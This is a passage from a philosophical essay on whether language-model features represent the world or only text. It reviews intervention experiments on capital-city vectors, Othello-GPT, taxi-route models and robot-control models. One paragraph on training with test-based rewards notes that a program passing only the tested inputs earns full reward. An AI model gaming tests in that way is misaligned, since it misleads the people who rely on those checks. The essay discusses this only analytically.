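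Being misled by text is therefore no evidence that a model's states are about text. It doesn't follow that they are about the world, because we have other grounds for saying that the teacher's thoughts are. One is that she can think both that the atlas shows mountains at Kong and that there are mountains there, while the text reading needs only one thought. After reading Binger, she would give up the second thought and keep the first. Researchers could look for the same separation in a model by giving it an old atlas entry and then Binger's report, and checking whether one internal state changes while another, for what the atlas shows, stays the same. Finding two such states would count against the crudest text reading, but a more careful defender would say that one is about this atlas and the other about what writers generally accept.

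Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues for a stronger condition, on which a state can misrepresent only if its failure counts as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgment. The teacher could meet this condition by going to West Africa and finding a plain where she expected a ridge, whereas a text model can only receive another document. But the condition may be too strict, since the teacher's belief would be false even if she never travelled and nobody corrected her.

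How the system uses the state seems more promising. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) argues that information and use are enough for representation if they enable robust behaviour related to the thing represented and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The paper deliberately leaves open whether models represent the world or only features of text. The teacher's behaviour related to mountains includes packing boots, but a text model only handles sentences, so its use of the state fits both readings, as with the "cat" feature. Testing one reading against the other by intervention, as Williams proposes for capital cities, would require a case where they imply different outputs.

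The atlas suggests such a case. Suppose every sentence about the Mountains of Kong in the training text describes them as real, but traders' journals in the same text record rivers flowing straight through the supposed range. A model that tracked what people write about the mountains should keep affirming that they exist, while one that tracked the geography might come to give them a low probability, because the rivers could not run where they do if the mountains were there. A defender of the text reading could reply that the model's state is about what a well-informed writer would say after putting all the journals together. But then it is hard to specify what that writer would say without mentioning where the mountains are.

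## Experiments that change a model's internal states

Whether a model tracks geography or only what people write about it depends partly on how it uses its internal states. Researchers can study this by changing a state partway through the network, running the remaining layers and comparing the new output with the original.

Williams thinks such experiments have to answer two questions. One, which he calls causal sensitivity, is whether later processing depends on the relations among internal states that are supposed to match the world. Shea gives an example in which it doesn't. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and someone could probably pair a person's neurons with nearby objects so that the differences in hue matched some difference among the objects. But no process in the brain responds to a neuron's hue, so the match doesn't explain anything the person does.

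If researchers change a model's state for Paris and get a different answer, they have shown that this state affects the output. But the question is about relations, so they also need to show that the model uses the position of "Paris" relative to "France".

The other question, success relevance, is whether the system does its task better when the relation matches the world more closely. The match between a frog's brain and the asteroids would fail this test, no matter how sensitive the brain was to the distances between its own states.

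### The capital-city vector

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied how GPT2-Medium, a 24-layer model, answers a question about the capital of Poland after an example about France and Paris. They converted the model's activity at each layer into words. The top word was "Poland" in layer 18 and "Warsaw" after layer 19. Each layer's block of artificial neurons adds a vector to the current activity, and the vector added in layer 19 produced this change.

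Merullo and colleagues saved that vector, which came from a question about Poland, and tested it on nonsense prompts. A prompt such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free" contains no hint about capitals, and the model predicts "China" as the next word. When they replaced the additions in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, the model's top prediction became "Beijing".

However, the vector made the correct capital the top prediction in only 21.3% of cases across 248 countries and territories, though it raised the capital's typical rank from about tenth to about third. In about 37% of cases it had no real effect. Usually the country's name stayed on top, but sometimes another city appeared, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had never firmly learned the capitals of countries that people seldom write about. The effect on capitals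 was weaker in GPT-J, a larger model. The mechanism also seems to work only for one-to-one relations, which excludes official languages, for example, because several countries can share one.

Williams treats this as a hint of causal sensitivity. He suggests, "somewhat speculatively", that the model computes the step from "France" to "Paris" and then applies it to "Poland". The experiment shows that later layers respond to the step when someone supplies it, but not that the model computed it from the example in the prompt.

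The experiment also doesn't show which correspondence explains the model's success. Li and colleagues point out in their work on world models that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough direction from countries to capitals. The step from country to capital could therefore match either a political relation between places or a pattern in how people use the places' names.

A follow-up, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), separates some of the candidates. A model's state for "boat" has to hold information about the word (it begins with "b" and rhymes with "coat") as well as about boats (they float). The paper reports that arithmetic on meanings works well only in the part of the activity that carries meaning, while arithmetic on spelling works better in another part. This counts against the view that the capital-city step is about the words as strings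 of letters. It doesn't show whether the step is about capitals or about what people write about capitals, since both are matters of meaning.

### Pushing a city towards its true coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark had read locations from a model's activity without testing whether the model used them. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, ran that test on two smaller models. They trained a probe to predict a city's latitude and longitude from its internal state h, and then changed the state step by step:

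h ← h − ∂L/∂h,

where L is the probe's error. Each step moves the state towards one from which the probe would read the city's true coordinates, and reversing the sign moves it away from them.

Researchers changed GPT-Neo's layer 12 state for a city's name and had the model complete the sentence "*city* is located in the country of". After 80 steps, the model's accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points when the steps were towards the true coordinates and fell by 49.6 points, to nearly zero, when they were away from them.

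Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was so small because the model was already near its best. But a fall of 49.6 points to nearly zero means that it started at only about 50%, which left plenty of room to improve. Perhaps the coordinates were already good and the mistakes arose elsewhere, for instance in linking a region to its country. The large fall is also hard to interpret, because pushes towards the right coordinates shrink as the state gets close, while pushes away can produce patterns of activity that no real sentence does, which might make almost any task fail. Chen and colleagues checked that random changes of the state did no harm in a related test, but they don't report this check for the sentence test.

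A related test used a separate classifier, trained to name a city's country from the model's last layer. Pushing the model's state for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered its scores for Japan and South Korea. These changes are more specific than a general loss of accuracy, but they were too small to change the classifier's answer.

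Williams accepts that this is the right sort of experiment, but he has two criticisms. First, Chen and colleagues scored the models on truth, although the models had received only pre-training and so, by his account, their task is to predict text. Second, they tested only the match with real geography. They would also need to strengthen and weaken a rival, such as the match with word patterns, and compare the effects.

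*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies three directions in a model's activity that seem to represent objects' positions. The researchers shifted the model's representation of an object along these directions and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the shift in all 100 trials for "above", "below" and "left", in 79 for "right", in 62 for "in front" and in 5 for "behind". If the model used a real front-to-back axis, shifts in opposite directions along it should work about equally well. The 62 successes for "in front" may partly reflect a tendency to give that answer.

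### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a cleaner test because the board has a definite state after every move. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 grid, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move, and it was not told that the token C4 names a square next to B4.

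"Emergent World Representations" reports that Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that the model hadn't memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without the games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games. That copy made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, little better than on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. Next, they chose a square, such as one holding a white disc, and changed the network's activity until the probe read that square as black. They had to repeat the change in each later layer, because those layers also draw on earlier activity that still reflects the old board. The network's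 predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the edited board.

The edit did not change the list of moves in the prompt. Because the moves in an Othello game determine the board, the network's internal board now contradicted its input, and its predictions followed the internal board. This is good evidence that later layers rely on this internal board and don't work out legal moves from the list.

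The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the original probes had a hidden layer, so they could do some computing themselves and may have worked out the board from a simpler record of the moves. Neel Nanda and colleagues removed most of this worry in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), which found that linear probes do work if they read each square as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Changing the model's activity along the directions these probes found changed its predicted moves accordingly.

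Arithmetic explains why the linear probes had failed to recover disc colours. Let s be +1 if the player to move holds a square and −1 if the opponent does, and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when s × t = 1. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so it can recover s but cannot multiply it by t. The network's states therefore record who holds each square relative to the player whose turn it is, which is what matters for choosing a legal move.

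According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier studies agree that the network first updates its internal board and then uses it to find legal moves. It also tracks which discs have just changed colour. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models of different designs on the game and report that all learned similar features of the board.

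### Taxi routes and an impossible map

A network can predict legal moves without representing the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the grid is full. A player can drop a disc into any column that isn't full, so a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

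They therefore devised stricter tests and applied them to models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". One model learned from shortest routes, and a larger one from random walks.

The compression test compares two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same ones after each. The distinction test compares routes that reach different points and measures how many of the real differences in legal continuations the model reproduces.

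| Test | Model trained on shortest routes | Model trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A probe reads the current intersection | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that the models' routes implied. Even for the random-route model, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To see whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to correct routes, and the resulting map was much closer to the real map of Manhattan. They also forced detours by replacing 1% of the turns with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. The share of valid routes from the shortest-route model then fell from 99% to 66%.

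Their tests also showed that Othello-GPT did well when trained on random games, but when trained on championship games, which are far fewer and more alike, it failed to recognise most pairs of openings that lead to the same board.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal states of the random-route model and reached a different conclusion about it. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activity over rides at that intersection and subtracted the overall average to get a direction. Using these directions, they could identify the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

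They then moved the taxi by editing its state. They chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the destination but needed different moves to reach it. When the taxi arrived at X, they changed the activity in layer 11:

h ← h + 1.5u(T) − 1.5u(X).

In 93.0% of 200 cases, the model then made the move that leads from T to the destination. It never made that move without the edit, and made it in only 8.0% of cases when the edit used the directions of random intersections. This low rate shows that the edit worked by specifying a particular place, not merely by disturbing the network.

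Beckmann and colleagues found that a model with a good map can still produce impossible streets because it loses track of its position. The directions for more than 4,500 intersections lie mostly in 244 dimensions, so they overlap. Training almost never included rides that had already run long and were still far from their destination. In that situation, the signal for the true position weakens, and the direction for another intersection can become more active. The model then makes a move that is legal at that other intersection but not at the true one. In the 146 pairs of routes they inspected from the compression test, the model represented the correct shared intersection every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test.

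Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691 and success on the hardest detours from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their explanation, but many failures remain. Their reply also applies mainly to models trained on random routes. In the shortest-route model, only 12.7% of intersections passed the 90% test, so Vafa and colleagues' conclusion about that model largely holds.

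A probe can find information that a model may not use. Beckmann and colleagues could read latitude and longitude almost perfectly from the intersection directions (R² = 0.988), but they say they have not shown that the model uses these coordinates. They did show that it uses a "goal compass", which records the direction of the destination. When they removed the compass, the model still made legal moves but seldom reached distant destinations.

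They conclude that the model meets Williams's condition, since its map matches the streets and the model uses the match to navigate. This is probably the best case so far of an exploited correspondence in a network trained only on sequences. But the distality problem remains. The routes came from a program that used a digital map of Manhattan, so the causal chain runs from street to digital map to route to token. If the digital map had included a street that the city closed years ago, training would have rewarded the model for predicting routes along it. So the model's match with the digital map explains its success, and its match with Manhattan does so only where the digital map is accurate.

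### Why a change in the output is not enough

Suppose researchers strengthen a "cat" feature and the model starts writing about cats. It is tempting to conclude that the feature is about cats. But an intervention acts in the middle of the chain:

cat → writer's thought → word → token → **feature** → output

By setting the feature directly, the researchers cut it off from its usual causes, so the change in its value doesn't come from a cat or from anything a writer has said. The experiment measures P(output | the feature is set to this value), which would be the same whether the feature was about cats, the word "cat" or human talk of cats. Similarly, if stimulating a toad's T5(2) cells with an electrode made the toad snap, that would show that the cells drive snapping but not whether they represent a worm or a pattern on the retina.

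A text model's output is poor evidence of whether a feature is about a word or about the thing the word names, because the output is always text. A feature that only prepared the word "Warsaw" and a feature about the Polish capital would both change the output to "Warsaw".

If an edit to a model's internal state changes many of its outputs, that can rule out the narrowest readings of what the state is about. One edit to Othello-GPT's representation of the board changes which of many squares the model predicts to be legal moves, so the edited state can't just be a preparation for one token. If changing a model's state for Poland's capital also changed its answers about where the parliament meets and where ambassadors live, that state would be more than a link between two names. But a state about what people write would have the same effects, because people write about parliaments and ambassadors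 in the same articles as capitals.

### The head-to-head test

The experiment that Williams proposes for pairs such as Australia and Sydney avoids this difficulty by comparing two interventions. For a pre-trained model, it would go like this:

1. Make two lists that pair each country with a city. One list gives the capital, and the other gives the city that the training text most often mentions with the country. The lists agree for most countries, so the test depends on those where they differ.
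2. Record the model's states for the countries and cities at one layer, and measure how well their arrangement matches each list.
3. Adjust the arrangement slightly towards the facts, keeping its match with the text list the same. Run the rest of the network and record how much probability it gives to the words that actually come next in a varied set of passages.
4. Go back to the original states, make an adjustment of the same size towards the text list, and score the model in the same way.
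5. Compare the gains, and repeat at other layers.

If the model uses a correspondence with real capitals, the adjustment towards the facts should help more at some layer. Weakening that correspondence should also do more damage than weakening the other.

Williams leaves the measure in step 2 open. Merullo and colleagues' vector suggests one. If c is the state for a country, k the state for its capital, m the state for the city most often mentioned with it, and v the step from countries to capitals, the mismatches are

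F = Σ ‖c + v − k‖² for the facts, and T = Σ ‖c + v − m‖² for the text.

Step 3 then lowers F without changing T, and step 4 does the reverse.

Moving a model towards the facts need not make it worse at predicting writers who are sometimes wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the test passages all concern Australia's capital. Half come from careful writers, who put "Canberra" 95% of the time, and half from careless ones, who put it 45% of the time and otherwise write "Sydney". Williams's two models start with the same probabilities. One looks up the real capital and then adjusts for the writer, while the other goes straight from word patterns to a city.

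| Model and adjustment | P("Canberra"), careful writers | P("Canberra"), careless writers | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, before | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Looks up the capital, moved towards the facts | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Looks up the capital, moved towards the text | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Uses word patterns, moved towards the facts | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Uses word patterns, moved towards the text | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

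A clearer record of the fact helps the model that looks up the capital predict which answer a careless writer would get wrong. In the other model, the same adjustment only makes "Canberra" more likely everywhere.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison yet. Beckmann and colleagues use a similar method, with fixed-size edits and random controls, but the routes in their setting always match the digital map, so there is no competing explanation to test the map against.

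Choosing the rival account would be the hardest part. A simple count of which city occurs most often with "Australia" is a weak rival because it ignores whether the passage is about government or surfing. A stronger one would record which city writers name in each kind of passage. But pre-training scores a model on how well it predicts what those writers say, so the more complete the rival account, the harder it is for the facts to outperform it. The choice of passages also matters, because travel writing would favour Sydney and almanacs would favour Canberra.

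The test needs cases where the structure of the world and the structure of text about it can vary separately, and many of the best-known correspondences don't provide them. In the circle of months that Karkada and colleagues studied, the time of year controls all the relevant word statistics, so adjusting a model's internal states towards the calendar would be nearly the same as adjusting them towards the way people write about it.

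Williams would score a model fine-tuned on human ratings by counting its true answers. This biases the test towards the facts instead, because adjusting a late layer towards the facts could make true answers more likely whatever the model normally does there. Stronger evidence would be a pre-trained model that predicts text better after an adjustment towards the facts, or a fine-tuned model that answers more truthfully after an adjustment towards word patterns. Testing the fine-tuned model would also require a country whose capital the raters got wrong, to separate the facts from the raters' beliefs.

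## Models that act through tools and robots

Researchers can't easily tell whether a feature is about cats or the word "cat" by editing a text model's internal states, because the output is text either way. If a model can act, they can also examine its actions. For example, when someone asks a model controlling a robot arm to pick up a toy cat, the arm may grasp the toy, a box with "cat" printed on it, or nothing.

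Baker and colleagues use prism glasses to show what action can add to information. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image may reach left for a cup that is on the right. Her visual states carry as much information about the cup as anyone else's, so the reason to call them mistaken comes from her failed reach rather than from the information they carry.

### Where success is decided

How a model uses a feature can help determine what the feature is about only if something makes that use succeed or fail. Success or failure occurs in different places for a chatbot, a model with tools and a robot.

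Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether lilies are safe for her cat. It answers that they are poisonous, so she moves the vase. The advice protects her cat because lilies are poisonous to cats, whatever people write about them. But she, not the model, connects the words to the vase and the cat. The cat's health has no effect on the model unless she reports it and the developers train on her report.

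When a model uses tools, its output can have effects without a reader acting on it. If it issues a command to delete the file "cat.jpg", the command's success depends on whether the file exists, not on whether a note in the same folder lists it as deleted. The model's words therefore refer to the file, and its actions can affect it. Whether the picture shows a cat matters only if the user asked for pictures of cats to be deleted. Williams describes a model that acts in a web browser as an intermediate case between a chatbot and a language model built into a robot.

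| What the model produces | What completes the action | What the model must be right about |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | A reader who acts on it | Lilies and cats |
| A command | A computer | The file |
| A movement | A robot arm | The toy cat's position and shape |

### Rewards from an environment

On theories that tie content to history, one successful action doesn't give a feature a function. Some process has to strengthen the states that lead to success. Fine-tuning on human ratings does this using raters' opinions, but developers can also base the reward on an automatic check.

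For example, they can ask a model to repair a program and then run tests on the result. If the reward R is 1 when the tests pass and 0 when they fail, the simplest version of the method changes each weight w in proportion to

(R − b) × ∂ log P(attempt) / ∂w,

where b is the average reward. Suppose a weather program's documentation says that a function returns temperatures in Celsius, but it actually returns Fahrenheit. In ten attempts, the model follows the documentation eight times and fails, and runs the function first twice and passes. The average reward is 0.2, so training makes each successful attempt more probable with a strength of 0.8 and each failure less probable with a strength of 0.2. A rater who had only read the documentation would have preferred the failures.

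DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, partly in this way, rewarding it for correct final answers to mathematics problems and for programs that passed tests. The mathematics rewards still relied on answers people had supplied in advance, whereas the programs had to run.

Reward for passing tests is a better reason than human approval to think that training can give a state a function that concerns something other than what people write. The reward is explained by what a function the code calls actually returns, rather than by its documentation. But the reward still depends on the tests, and a program that gives the right output only for the tested inputs earns full reward.

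The argument also applies only to what the tests depend on. Training on software could give some features the function of representing files or units of temperature, but the argument doesn't extend to features for cats, because cats don't affect whether a weather program passes its tests.

### Robots that learn by copying

The best-known robot-control models built on language models are called vision-language-action models. Developers start with a model trained on images and text, then fine-tune it on recordings of a robot arm doing tasks. The model receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and learns to produce the recorded movements.

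The training penalty measures how far the model's movements differ from the recorded ones, not whether the model's movements would have got the bowl onto the cabinet. The training therefore resembles that of the sensorigraph network, which predicts recordings of other people's lives. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Gato, a real system that learned from text, images, button presses and the forces in a robot's joints, as a small step towards their imaginary one. They argue that neither having a body nor being trained on images is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding.

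The comparison isn't exact, because a robot-control model's predictions do move an arm. Developers can also keep only the recordings in which the task succeeded, so the world has some influence on what the model learns. But that influence is indirect, because the recorded actions came from whoever or whatever controlled the arm at the time.

### Making an arm move "low" or "slow"

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether labels taken from words predict what a robot does. Each artificial neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's activity, multiplied by how active the neuron is. They identified the words that each vector makes more probable, and found recognisable themes about as often after robot training as before. They then picked groups of neurons whose words related to being slow, fast, low or high,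 and held those neurons' activity at a chosen value while the model ran.

In simulation, activating the "fast" groups of neurons produced movements about 28% larger on average than activating the "slow" groups. The team also fine-tuned a model on 75 recordings of a real arm lifting a toy penguin to different heights, with instructions that didn't mention height. When they forced the "low" neurons on, the arm's path was lower than in any other condition. Forcing random neurons on made little difference, and adding the word "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than forcing the "low" neurons on.

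The labels predicted only half of the results. Forcing the "high" or "fast" neurons on produced much the same movements as leaving the model unchanged. The team suggests this may be because the model already treats its normal movements as high and fast. In the speed test, unlike the height test, the team only computed the movements the model would have made under each condition, while the arm always carried out the unaltered ones. The team also warns that a vector associated with "up" in one setting may behave differently in another.

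Still, the "low" result shows that these neurons weren't merely preparing the model to write "low", since its output consisted of movements. Experiments on text models could not show this. The neurons affect the height of the arm, which is a property of the robot's own movement, so the result is weak evidence about features for cats or bowls. Those objects are separate from the robot and can be somewhere other than where the model represents them as being.

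Khan and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder trained on text to steer a robot's gripper, according to *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026). Others have trained autoencoders on the activity of robot-control models, and *RoboIRS* (2026) describes several studies in which changing the resulting features changed the robot's behaviour. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) distinguishes general features shared by many episodes, such as those for grasping or lifting, from "memorized" ones tied to a particular episode, object or fragment of movement. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cautions that the states of robot-control models need not form clean concepts that carry over to new situations.

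### The object or its usual place

If the bowl sits in the same spot in every training recording, a feature labelled "bowl" could be about the bowl or about the spot. Grant and colleagues point out that steering a single feature can't show which, because the object and its location vary together in those recordings.

Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, recorded the internal states that a model called π0 formed for the words of an instruction and averaged them over 20 demonstrations of the task. On one set of simulated tasks, π0 succeeded 28% of the time with a blank instruction and 94% of the time when Li added these averages to its activity. Labeling the averages as representations of the objects named in the instruction could be misleading. When Li moved an object, the models he tested went to where it used to be, because they had associated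 its name, such as "cream cheese", with that place.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, looked for the cause in six models. They swapped the positions of the object named in the instruction and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. With five models, it closed almost exclusively at the named object's old position. With the sixth, π0.5, it usually did so too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

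In π0.5, the vectors for the object's name still drew information from the part of the image where the object now was. The name could affect the arm through two pathways. In one, the vectors for parts of the image incorporated the instruction, and the part of the network that generates movements then used those vectors. In the other, that part of the network used the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each pathway separately, using a stricter count that excluded cases where the object happened to land on another task's usual spot.

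| Condition | Reaches to the moved object, of 200 |
|---|---|
| No pathway blocked | 29 |
| Pathway through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct pathway blocked | 64 |

So the same word guided the arm towards the object by one pathway and towards the object's old place by the other. Without the direct pathway, and with everything in its original position, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. Both pathways led to the same spot throughout the LIBERO recordings, so success in those scenes is no evidence that the word stood for the object rather than the place.

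The results also suggest that training a model to act need not tie its states more closely to objects in the world. PaliGemma, the image-and-text model that π0 and π0.5 were built on, drew information from the moved object when given its name. π0 no longer did so after robot training.

In a more drastic intervention on a real arm driven by π0.5, Grant and colleagues recorded the activity of two late layers during one task and copied it into the same layers during another. The arm then carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials, and in 18 of 26 when the two tasks were swapped. When they also moved the recorded task's object by 10–15 cm, the arm went to where the object had been during the recording in all 50 trials, sometimes closing on nothing. Without the copied activity, it went to the object's new position.

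They conclude that the model has learned movements tied to fixed coordinates. The experiment supports this for the late layers, but copying old activity into a network also stops those layers from using the current picture. Even if the copied state had correctly represented the object's position during the recording, it would send the arm to the same wrong place once the object had moved. The unaltered model found the moved object, which suggests that earlier states respond to where it is.

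Training with the objects in many places would make these candidates easier to separate. Going to the usual place would then often be wrong, so only states that followed the object would help the model match the recordings. Putting a model into a robot doesn't by itself make the candidates easier to separate.

### Whether content changes on deployment

Suppose developers load the same weights into a chatbot and a robot that feeds cats. The main argument for considering use when deciding what a feature represents is that the robot's "cat" feature helps it succeed only if there is a cat where the robot puts the food. On Millikan's and Shea's theories, this kind of fact supports the view that the feature represents cats rather than the word "cat".

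One objection is that the feature formed during pre-training and may keep the content it had then. The usual reply is that functions can change. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly. But feathers gained this new function because flight affected which animals survived, so the reply works only if some process favours the feature because it helps feed cats. If nobody retrains the model or selects it for its results, there may be no such process. On Shea's theory, though, it might be enough that the owners kept the robot because it fed their cats.

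Another objection is that a feature's content would depend on where someone installed the model. The same feature in two identical networks might be about what people write when the network runs a chatbot, and about cats when it runs a robot. Williams makes a model's success depend partly on its environment and on the tasks people give it, which suggests that content could vary in this way. But he also thinks that past training determines which outcomes count as successes, so installing the model would not immediately change the content.

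It isn't absurd that what a feature is about might vary with where the model is deployed. If someone moved from Earth to Twin Earth, we would naturally say that her "water" thoughts were still about H₂O when she landed and came to be about XYZ only after she had lived there for a while. The bigger problem is practical, since an analyst might label a feature correctly in a chatbot and find the label wrong in a robot running the same weights.

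Deployment may instead reveal content that the feature already had. Baker and colleagues describe a rat whose states carry information about the texture of a maze's walls. The information is useless while the rat is looking for food, but useful when it looks for a place to climb out. It would be odd to say that the states came to be about texture only when the rat began to climb.

Someone who thinks the "cat" feature is about writing can reply that the robot may succeed because people's writing is a good guide to cats. A tourist can likewise find a cathedral with a map, and her success doesn't turn the map's symbol into a cathedral. Cases where the writing is wrong help distinguish the two readings. Many people write that milk is good for cats, although it upsets the stomachs of many adult cats. If the robot's developers rewarded it for keeping the cats well, training would weaken whatever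 states led it to pour milk, even if everyone went on recommending milk. After enough such corrections, it would be hard to explain the feature's role without mentioning cats. A robot that learned only by copying people who pour milk would not be corrected in this way.

### Cameras and eyes

If we accept that the toad's cells are about worms, we can't conclude that a robot's "cat" feature is about patterns in a camera image, rather than cats, merely because the robot receives pixels. Animals also perceive the world only through their senses.

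Millikan's rule could exclude the pixels as what the feature is about, just as it excluded the toad's retinal pattern. If a projector displays a cat on the floor, the robot puts down food, but no cat is there to eat it.

But this works only if failure has consequences for the system, as it does for a toad. A robot's developers may use a second camera to judge whether a task is complete, and then a projected cat bending over the bowl could earn the same reward as a real one. Training would then favour the link to the image. If a sensor weighed the remaining food instead, a projection would be less likely to earn the reward, but a dog eating the food could still earn it.

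Li's study and most of Zhang and colleagues' tests used LIBERO, a simulator that stores a bowl as a set of numbers and draws an image from them. It uses those numbers to check for success, so the task requires a simulated bowl to be in the right place. But the feature may have first formed during training on photographs of real bowls and sentences about them. If its content has been the same throughout, success in the simulator can't be what determined it.
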